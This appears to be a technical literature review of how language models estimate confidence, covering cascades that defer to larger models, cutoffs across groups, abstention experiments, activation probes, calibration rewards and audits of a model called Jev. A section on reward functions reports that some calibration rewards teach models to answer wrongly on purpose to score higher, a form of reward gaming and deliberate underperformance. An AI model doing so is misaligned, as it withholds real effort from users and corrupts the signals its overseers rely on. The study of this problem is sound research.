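Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, found that a poorly chosen score can make a cascade worse than deferring questions at random. They tested FLAN-T5 models, which are small and old by current standards, but the cause is not specific to those models. The probability of a whole answer tends to fall as the answer gets longer, so a cutoff on it mostly defers long answers. Averaging the log-probabilities overcorrected and deferred too many short ones. In their translation tests,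 later tokens tended to have higher probabilities, which raises the average for long answers.

On a measure that covers all deferral rates, whole-answer probability scored 13% below random deferral on trivia questions, while average token log-probability scored 4% above it. On French-to-English translation, whole-answer probability scored 3% above random and the average scored 1% below. Many of the longest translations contained repeated phrases, so length was a useful sign of a poor translation.

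Gupta and colleagues also trained a small network to decide when to defer, using the lowest token probability and other points in the distribution. The network was the most consistent method across their tasks and scored 15% above random on the trivia questions.

### When both models find the same questions hard

Deferring a question helps only if the cheap model is wrong and the costlier one is right. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for the gain in accuracy over deferring the same number of questions at random. For two models, averaged over all deferral rates, it is

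gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(R₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(R₂ − ½)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the cheaper and more expensive models. R₁ is the AUROC of the cheaper model's confidence scores for predicting whether its own answers are correct, and R₂ is the AUROC of the same scores for predicting whether the more expensive model's answers are correct.

Suppose the cheap model is right 70% of the time, the expensive model is right 85% of the time, and R₁ is 0.80. If R₂ is 0.60, the gain is 5.0 percentage points. If R₂ is also 0.80, because both models tend to get the same questions wrong, the gain is only 2.5 points, even though the cheap model's errors are ranked equally well in both cases.

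Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of scoring confidence. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models didn't improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

Simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.90 made a third model useful on four of the five benchmarks when they reflected only each model's own mistakes. The gains disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard the question was for the other models.

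Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, show how easily a test can overstate a signal's value. They measured disagreement in meaning between ten sampled answers from a small model. On invented arithmetic problems, this disagreement predicted the small model's mistakes with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A rule that counted digits and operations in the question did about as well, at 0.839 and 0.830, without running a model.

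On school mathematics problems, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.649 for the number of steps in the reference solution. Disagreement had a lower AUROC, 0.734, for predicting whether the larger model would correct a mistake.

Deferring 56% of these problems to the larger model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the larger model alone, because the cascade kept some of the small model's correct answers to problems the larger model would have got wrong. But the cascade cost 39% more than always using the larger model, since it needed ten answers from the small model for every problem. Using five samples instead of ten ranked errors about as well and made some cascades cheaper than the larger model, with equal or better accuracy.

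### Recent cascades in practice

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested stated confidence on 2,100 marking decisions from Khan Academy, an education non-profit. The models judged whether students had shown that they understood a mathematical idea. Agreement with expert markers is measured here by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement:

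| Cheap and larger model | AUROC of stated confidence | Deferred | Agreement, larger model alone | Agreement, cascade | Cost saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.819 | 0.802 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.770 | 0.763 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 0.810 | 0.783 | 81% |

Only the Gemini cascade lost a statistically significant amount of agreement. Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, nearly all close to 100%, so the cutoff could barely separate its answers. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, which led to many unnecessary deferrals.

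A single cheap model can outperform a cascade and cost less. Claude Haiku alone reached an agreement of 0.783 at $1.64 per thousand decisions, while the GPT cascade reached 0.763 at about $3.50. Haiku's confidence was much less useful on the 10% of decisions on which the expert markers disagreed, where its AUROC fell to 0.620.

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) tested a cascade on 75,000 search queries from a photo-management product. The models had to extract details such as the camera and lens. Kotte converted the small model's token probabilities into error probabilities with isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls. This reduced ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, whereas temperature scaling reduced it to 0.08.

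Kotte reports a 31% saving over always using the larger model, with an F1 score of 0.91 instead of 0.93. But the calculation leaves out the cost of running the small model on deferred queries, which is necessary to produce their confidence scores. The reported figures imply that the cascade deferred about 53% of queries. Adding the missing cost reduces the saving to about 13%.

Kotte also credits calibration with most of the benefit. But isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so a cutoff tuned on the raw scores could have made the same decisions, apart from ties. Calibration can change the decisions when a program compares the confidence of two models. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) fitted temperatures before making such comparisons, which improved accuracy on every language dataset tested.

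Training can reduce deferrals further. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a local model deferred mathematics questions based on its stated confidence, with accuracy loss limited to 2%. Adding a calibration training stage before one reinforcement-learning method cut the share of deferred questions from 82.9% to 33.3%.

### One cutoff for different groups

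A confidence cutoff that improves overall accuracy can still make a system less accurate for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using image and text classifiers on five datasets. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, withholding the least confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

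On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the cutoff rose. This can happen when a model is often confidently wrong about a group. Here are 100 invented cases from such a group:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 10 | 35 |
| Wrong | 30 | 25 |

With no cutoff, 45% of the answers are right. Withholding the low-confidence answers leaves 40, of which only 25% are right.

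Misleading clues can make a model confident in wrong answers. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube in an X-ray. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. Jones and colleagues found that withholding low-confidence answers helped every group when the model had been trained to have similar accuracy across groups, but this requires training data labeled by group.

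Language models show similar problems across topics and difficulty levels. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested three small models on multiple-choice questions, with a 10% limit on errors. When the mix of questions shifted, a single cutoff broke the limit in up to 47% of trials. For two of the models, separate cutoffs by topic and difficulty kept errors within the limit in all 500 trials on school science questions, but lowered coverage, the share of questions answered, by 22 to 37 percentage points. Dividing the questions by difficulty was essential, because separate cutoffs by topic alone left the violation rate at 11%, the same as with a single cutoff.

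Whether a cascade helps can also depend on the type of error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) passed low-confidence cases along a chain of models that looked for false statements. For three types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when the first model deferred 20% to 30% of cases. For another type, every deferral rate tested lowered accuracy.

Equal coverage, meaning that the model answers the same share of inputs from each group, is hard to achieve with a single cutoff. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, proves that coverage is equal at every possible cutoff only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. Even with equal coverage, accuracy could still differ between groups.

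Hu's moderation results suggest that separate cutoffs are worth testing but don't always help. Reviewing the least confident half of answers within each benchmark, instead of the least confident half overall, lowered OLMo's remaining error rate from 0.247 to 0.193 but raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 0.084 to 0.097. Hu didn't break the results down by dialect or social group, so the results can't show whether a moderation cutoff affects different speakers equally.

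## Experiments on whether models know and act on their own reliability

In the experiments so far, software outside the model compared a score with a cutoff. That would be unnecessary if the model could judge its own answers and withhold the doubtful ones. Even if it can't, its activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply) might provide a better score than its output probabilities do.

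### Asking a model about its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested both ideas on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the first method, the model answers a question, is given its answer back, and chooses between "True" and "False". The confidence score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True".

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers also helped, though less with code and long mathematical solutions. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, presumably because a model's own mistakes are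 the ones it rates as plausible.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. The softmax cannot give every listed answer a low probability, and adding such an option is therefore a weak remedy.

For their second method, they trained the model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, before it had written anything. The training target was the share of 30 sampled answers that were right. They called this score P(IK), for "I know". These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

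| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story endings and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story endings | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Code | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained score ranked arithmetic questions very well but story endings poorly. Its calibration transferred less well than its ranking, and the score was mostly too low on new tasks. It was low on nearly every story-ending question, so a cutoff chosen on trivia would have withheld almost every answer there. Broader training helped even with school mathematics, which was not in either version's training data.

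Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that the model might be learning how hard questions are in general, rather than whether it can answer them. To check, they compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data. Each model predicted its own success only somewhat better than the other's.

### Does low confidence make a model abstain?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA's short factual questions into four-option multiple choice and ran an experiment in four phases:

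1. The model picks one of the four options. The researchers record the probability of its choice and, in a separate request, ask it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale.
2. The model sees the same questions with a fifth option, which is to abstain.
3. The researchers alter the model's activations to raise or lower its confidence.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a stated cutoff, which ranges from 0% to 100%.

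In Phase 1, GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right. Its raw probabilities were much too high, and fitting a temperature on a separate set of 1,000 questions gave a value of 4.1. At that temperature, a raw probability of 99.9% becomes about 70% if the other three options share the remainder equally. The rescaled scores had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90.

In Phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its Phase 1 confidence was the best predictor of which ones. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text through search. At a confidence of 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain. Abstention fell gradually as confidence rose, and the fitted curve implies that GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time at a confidence of 97%.

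An external confidence cutoff would have chosen which questions to answer better than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the 434 questions it answered, only five points above its accuracy on the full set. If the AUROC of 0.90 holds for these questions, the 434 most confident Phase 1 answers would have been at least 81% accurate. Below that accuracy, too many wrong answers would rank above right ones in confidence for the AUROC to reach 0.90. The prompt may explain part of the gap, since it warned that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one.

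Phase 2 shows only a correlation. Something else, such as an obscure topic, could lower confidence and separately make the model abstain. Phase 3 deals with this by changing the activations while keeping the question the same. It used Gemma 3 27B, an open model, because the method needs access to the activations. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations on 25 questions where the best answer scored far above the abstain option, and on 25 where it scored only slightly above. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while Gemma answered other questions. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time with no change, 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence.

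This is good evidence that something in those activations controls abstention, which the correlation could not establish. It is weaker evidence that confidence in the answer controls it, because Kumaran and colleagues defined the direction partly by how strongly Gemma favoured abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the real answers. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than every other option. The shift they measured is therefore nearly the same as the change in behaviour it is meant to explain. Taking the direction from Phase 1, which had no abstain option, would have been a cleaner test, but they followed the usual practice of taking it from the setting in which they applied it.

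Abstaining also did little to improve Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered. When it abstained most, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When it abstained least, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right, so about half of the additional answers were correct.

A simple classifier applied to Gemma's activations just before the answer was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the rescaled output probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.62. Stated confidence was worse than the output probabilities at identifying errors, but it still helped predict abstention in all four models after accounting for those probabilities, so a signal can influence a model's decisions without being a good guide to accuracy.

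### Following a stated cutoff

Phase 4 tested whether a developer can tell the model what cutoff to use. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated cutoff rose, but it abstained far more often than instructed. At a stated cutoff of 46%, it abstained half the time even when its rescaled confidence was 80%.

The other models departed from the instruction in different ways. Kumaran and colleagues estimated how much weight each gave to its own confidence relative to the stated cutoff, where 1 means equal weight. The figure was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. With the original prompt, Gemma hardly ever abstained at cutoffs below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a cutoff of 100%.

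*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* examined this kind of instruction using the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. It tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of post-training. At a stated cutoff of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of short factual questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points. Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the cutoff.

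A model that abstains at about the same rate at every cutoff may still be following the instructions. If it gave nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, it should abstain on nearly everything at all three cutoffs. But without the added line, the models sometimes declined a question at one cutoff and answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of the chance of being right could produce. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for one version.

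The models may lack a usable estimate of their own reliability, so the study showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly at the cutoff and 0 means ignoring it, the average response was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers in the "I abstain" format, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

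The models' decisions about whether to answer were also only weakly related to their stated confidence. They were only 6 points more likely to answer when that confidence was above the cutoff than when it was below, and the difference disappeared under another grading method. The study also describes a similar earlier result from RiskEval, a 2026 test in which abstention barely changed with the stated penalty, although applying a cutoff to stated confidence afterwards improved the scores.

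Applying the cutoff outside the model gave the developer real control. The study recalibrated P(True) on labelled questions and released an answer only if the result was above the cutoff:

| Cutoff | Answered by the model's own decision | Accuracy | Answered with external cutoff | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

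The first two columns of results use the "I abstain" format. At 0.5, the external cutoff scored clearly higher under the stated rule, mainly because the model answered many more questions with it. At 0.75, the difference was too small to show which scored higher.

These findings mostly fit with those of Kumaran and colleagues. One study tested whether confidence predicts which questions a model declines, and the other tested whether the model declines the right number for the stated cutoff. A model's confidence can predict which questions it declines even when it declines the wrong number, as with GPT-4o. The studies disagree on whether a higher stated cutoff increases abstention at all. Model size may explain this, since the larger model responded more to a supplied probability in three of the families tested. The prompts also differed, in that Kumaran and colleagues explicitly told GPT-4o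 to work out its confidence first and then compare it with the cutoff. Both studies found that wording has a large effect, so a rise in abstention after a new instruction is poor evidence that the model is applying the cutoff.

Training helped only partly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at confidence cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.9. At an untrained cutoff of 0.3, the model should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered fewer (17% versus 31%). Training on four cutoffs corrected this ordering, but abstention still depended on the requested reply format. At a cutoff of 0.75, asking for a reply of a few words raised the share of questions answered from 1% to over 90% for the model trained on two cutoffs, and to 93% for the model trained on four.

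### Training a model to predict its accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, repeated the P(IK) experiment with ten small open models and looked at what the trained score measures. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and kept the topics of the test questions separate from those used in training. For each question they compared the trained confidence with two quantities. One was accuracy, defined as the probability the model gives to the correct option. The other was consistency:

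consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities / log of the number of options)

Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. These invented cases show how the two can differ:

| Case | Correct option | Wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident and right | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
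| Undecided | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because after training a small add-on estimated it from the model's activations instead of the model writing a number.

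The average hides a problem on medical questions, where Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

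Yax and colleagues then tested every trained model on all the datasets. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely the trained confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

A confident error on an unfamiliar topic therefore gets a high score even after training, just like a confident right answer. Consistency depends only on the option probabilities, which a developer with log-probabilities already has, so the trained score adds little that could expose these errors on questions unlike its training data. It can identify types of question the model usually gets wrong when they resemble the training data, much as an outside examiner with a record of past results could.

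Yax and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind may not be detectable from inside the model, since a false belief can be as firm as a true one. Their results are consistent with that but don't prove it. The models were small, compressed to save memory, and answered without reasoning. A reasoning model might detect a contradiction while working through the problem, and a model with a search tool could look up the answer.

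### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, rather than add a predictor. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared reward functions for this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* and found that some teach the model to answer wrongly on purpose.

Suppose the reward is minus the squared error of the confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right does best to state 0.7, for an average reward of −0.21. But if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it makes no error and gets a reward of 0. Adding one point for each right answer removes the temptation. With confidence c, a right answer then earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². If the chance of being right is p and the model states c = p, the average reward is

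p − p(1 − p) = p²

This average is never below 0 and rises with p, so a model scores highest by answering as well as it can. Doubling the weight on the squared error changes the average to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model then scores higher on hard questions by giving up than by trying.

Training produced much the same pattern. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 3B on questions about supplied documents, some of which the researchers had removed:

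| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, with squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, with double squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The double weight reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on hard questions, as the formula predicts. On one set of mathematics problems it reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on another it made hardly any difference. One of the schemes that in theory give no incentive to fail still cut accuracy on easy problems in the first mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

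Tan and colleagues prove that every scheme of the safe kind amounts to Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule summed over a range of cutoffs, apart from a possible fixed bonus for right answers. The squared-error version gives more weight to low cutoffs than to high ones. This method is as principled as any in this section, since the reward is highest when the model answers as well as it can and reports its true chance of being right. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce that behaviour or that it will carry over to new questions, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues it did so only partly.

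Training a model directly on target confidences can also fail by teaching it to give nearly every answer the same confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that in two of three runs, OLMo 3 7B learned to state a confidence of 29% for about 99% of its answers. Its confidence was less biased than before training, but no cutoff could separate the answers that shared that value. The same training worked better on a Qwen model, which learned to use 14 different values.

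### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether its answer will be right. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a simple one in *No Answer Needed*. They recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model wrote anything, and averaged them separately for the questions it went on to get right and those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a question's score is how far its activations lie along it.

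They fitted the direction on trivia questions and tested it on others. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model:

| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Classifier using only the question's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 |
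| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 |
| School mathematics | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 |

The probe transferred well between kinds of factual question but was no better than chance on school mathematics. It gave good results with as few as 160 labelled questions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe predicted whether code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length.

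Cencerrado and colleagues did not compare their probe with token probabilities, and the two may carry largely the same information. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured such overlap using probes that predict a model's loss on the next token. Across 14 models, controlling for the probability of the top token and the size of the activations removed an average of 60% of the probes' correlation with the loss.

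What remained was clear in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but close to the detection limit in those with 3 and 8 billion. Carmichael also reports that, on question answering, a probe that flags 20% of cases catches about one in eight of the confident errors that output probabilities miss. Taken literally, that is no better than chance, since flagging 20% of cases at random would catch about one in five.

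A probe may detect only how hard a question is, rather than anything specific to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting one model's success from another model's activations on the same question. On full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own, partly because the models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

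Ashuach and colleagues therefore also analyzed just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Models seem to hold some private information about what they can recall, but most of a probe's success on ordinary tests comes from information another model could supply. A developer using a closed API might therefore be able to predict the closed model's errors reasonably well with a probe on an open model.

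How well probes transfer to other topics depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on a Llama model beat always guessing the more common outcome by 18.9 points on the dataset used for training and by 15.2 points on others. Probes on a Gemma model and a Qwen model did worse than this baseline on new datasets. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers built on individual neurons across 180 pairs of training and test subjects in five models, and found that they were largely specific to the subject they were trained on.

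Using a trained detector on a different model's activations is even harder. In a pilot study for *CHORD* (2026), three detectors worked well on the model they were trained on but performed almost at random on others. A developer who replaces the model should therefore expect to retrain the detector.

Probes also have difficulty detecting confident errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned knowledge, not whether the result is true. Standard detectors miss false answers whose activations largely overlap with those of correct answers, but easily detect those whose activations are clearly different. Probes may therefore be most useful for questions on which the model has little to recall, but output probabilities can often flag those questions too.

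### Turning these scores into decisions

A developer who adopts any of these methods still has to decide which scores are high enough. Using P(True) as a probability can lead to poor results, even though it looks like one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* applied a cutoff of 0.75 to OLMo 3 7B's raw P(True), with one point gained for a right answer and three lost for a wrong one. The system lost an average of 0.89 points per question. After recalibration on 100 labelled questions, it lost an average of 0.04. With 200, it gained 0.02, and with 2,540 it gained 0.04.

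The labels also have to come from questions like those the system will be asked. When the study recalibrated P(True) on trivia and applied the same cutoff to PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. Recalibrating on PopQA and testing on trivia made the system too cautious, which did less harm.

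Differences in the error rate between tuning and testing also cause trouble for detectors of false answers. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned cutoffs on one subject and tested them on another. Cutoffs tuned where false answers were common had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar subjects. On commonsense questions, where 2.5% of answers were false, they scored only 0.06, and flagging every answer would have scored about 0.05.

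Even when a confidence score separates correct from incorrect answers very well, decisions based on it can be unstable near the cutoff. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models on 100 trivia questions. The models made only nine and eight mistakes, so these figures are imprecise. Rewording the confidence prompt without changing its meaning changed 4% to 9% of the decisions at a cutoff of 0.8, although the answers being rated were the same. A developer who rewords the prompt should therefore recheck the cutoff on labelled cases.

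## Evidence from product audits and from people who read confidence scores

Most vendors of the chatbot services described earlier warn that their scores are not probabilities of being right. TypeSafe AI, by contrast, markets the probabilities from Jev, a model it released in September 2026, as calibrated. A program sends Jev some information and a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Outside researchers soon began testing these probabilities. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) found 28 papers on Jev and similar models from the first nine days after Jev's release.

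### What TypeSafe claims

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), announced the company's model, Jev. TypeSafe trains Jev with Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which aims at "answers with epistemically honest probabilities". Almeida also promises that higher confidence means higher accuracy, which is a claim about error ranking rather than calibration.

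TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward, according to Tang and Zheng. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Jev was trained with scoring-rule rewards like those in the previous section. The launch post contains no calibration figures. Islam (2026) notes in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* that TypeSafe used the predictions of larger models as its reference probabilities. A model that perfectly matched an overconfident larger model would be just as overconfident.

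Almeida's claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate is true in the narrow sense that Jev can't return an answer that isn't on the list, but it can still pick a wrong one. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) removed the right answer from some questions and offered "none of the above". Jev chose that option only about half the time.

For a choice among k options, Jev also returns a separate number called confidence. Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give the formula:

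confidence = (k × top probability − 1) / (k − 1)

A top probability of 0.90 becomes a confidence of 0.80 with two options, 0.87 with four and 0.90 with 77. A confidence cutoff of 0.85 would therefore withhold the two-option answer and release the other two. Developers who want to treat all three answers the same way can apply the cutoff to the top probability instead.

### The Texas crash narratives

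The most thorough audit so far uses the short accounts that Texas police officers write after road crashes. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) had Jev answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, at a total cost of $30.22. Sixteen were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a driver had been drinking or had fallen asleep.

Three trained coders then read 400 of the narratives without seeing Jev's answers. They used the same definitions that Jev had received and recorded what each narrative stated, not what had probably happened. Rafe and Das dropped the disputed and unclear judgments, which left 2,416, and weighted the results to represent a random sample of 150,000 narratives.

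Jev's decisions agreed well with the coders'. About 90% of its "yes" answers matched the coders', and it found about 92% of the cases they had marked "yes", giving an F1 score of 0.908. Counting every dropped case as a mistake would lower the score to 0.875.

The probabilities were not calibrated. Jev's average probability of "yes" was 4.8%, but the coders' labels implied a true rate of 2.7%. An analyst who added up the probabilities to estimate how often something happened would overcount by about 80%.

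Rafe and Das measured the error with a version of Cox's calibration test. The slope of 1.63 means that the probabilities were not extreme enough, and the intercept of −0.82 means that they were too high overall. Correcting for both changes a reported 5% to 0.4%, 50% to 31% and 90% to 94%. The great majority of Jev's answers were "no", and it was underconfident mainly about those.

The calibration error was 0.0231, compared with 0.027 for a program that gave every question a 0% chance of "yes". Errors of this size look harmless only because most of the events are rare.

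Rafe and Das recalibrated the scores using a curve with a slope and an intercept. They fitted it to half of the labelled narratives and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 50 random splits. The calibration error fell to 0.0069. A fitted temperature could not have made the same correction, because it leaves a yes-or-no probability of 50% at 50%. Eleven questions had enough "yes" labels for their own separate curves, and ten of them improved.

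Recalibration doesn't correct poor decisions. Jev did badly on four questions. When it flagged someone as not wearing a seat belt, it was right only 29% of the time, and it missed nearly half of the vehicle defects. Moving the cutoff for each question didn't reliably improve the results.

These differences matter when an agency plans human review. To raise the accuracy of Jev's "yes" answers to 90%, a person would have to read 0.8% of the flagged records overall, but 72% of those flagged for wrong-way driving. This gap would not show up under an ordinary 5% limit on the error rate, since a model could meet that limit by answering "no" to every record.

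The choice of labels also affected measured agreement. Rafe and Das compared Jev with both the human coders and the boxes that officers had filled in on the crash form. For drug involvement, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.96 with the coders and 0.48 with the form. Officers often describe something in the narrative that the form doesn't record, so a correct answer counts as a false alarm when scored against the form.

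Two general-purpose models judged the same narratives and stated their probabilities:

| Model | F1 | Calibration error | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 1.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 2.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the least accurate model but the best calibrated, while the most accurate model had the worst calibration. Sol used ordinary stated confidence, so good calibration here did not require a special interface for probabilities. Jev had such an interface and was still not well calibrated.

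### Events rarer than one in a hundred

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Rafe and Das never saw a zero in 2.4 million yes-or-no answers, so the lowest value was 0.01. If an event occurs in fewer than 1% of cases, the average probability Jev gives it must be too high, however good the model is.

Pregnancy is the clearest example. In 0.12% of narratives, Jev gave a probability above 0.5 that someone involved was pregnant. But its average probability was 1.18%, and four fifths of that average came from narratives given the minimum of 0.01. At these rates, adding up the probabilities across the full archive of about five million narratives would give about 59,000 crashes involving a pregnant person, while counting only the narratives above 0.5 would give about 6,000.

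Recalibration can lower the value attached to a reported 0.01, but if two narratives both received that score, it can't separate one with a true chance of one in 200 from one with a chance of one in a million. TypeSafe's documentation doesn't mention the rounding. Rafe and Das found it by looking at the distribution of the scores, which takes a few minutes and needs no labels.

### The same model on banking messages

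Islam, a data engineer at the consultancy Verne, ran a much smaller test and found the opposite error, overconfidence. Jev sorted 1,232 customer messages from the public dataset Banking77 into 77 intents. It was right 79.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 88.1%.

Jev's confidence scores were fairly reliable at the top of the scale but not in the middle. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Only 44% of the answers it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were right.

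A temperature fitted to 50 labelled messages cut the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Fitting it to 400 cut the median only to 0.058. Fifty labels may be enough because the method fits a single number. Some of the remaining error can't be corrected this way. If Jev reports 1.00 for one intent and 0 for all the others, no temperature can change those values.

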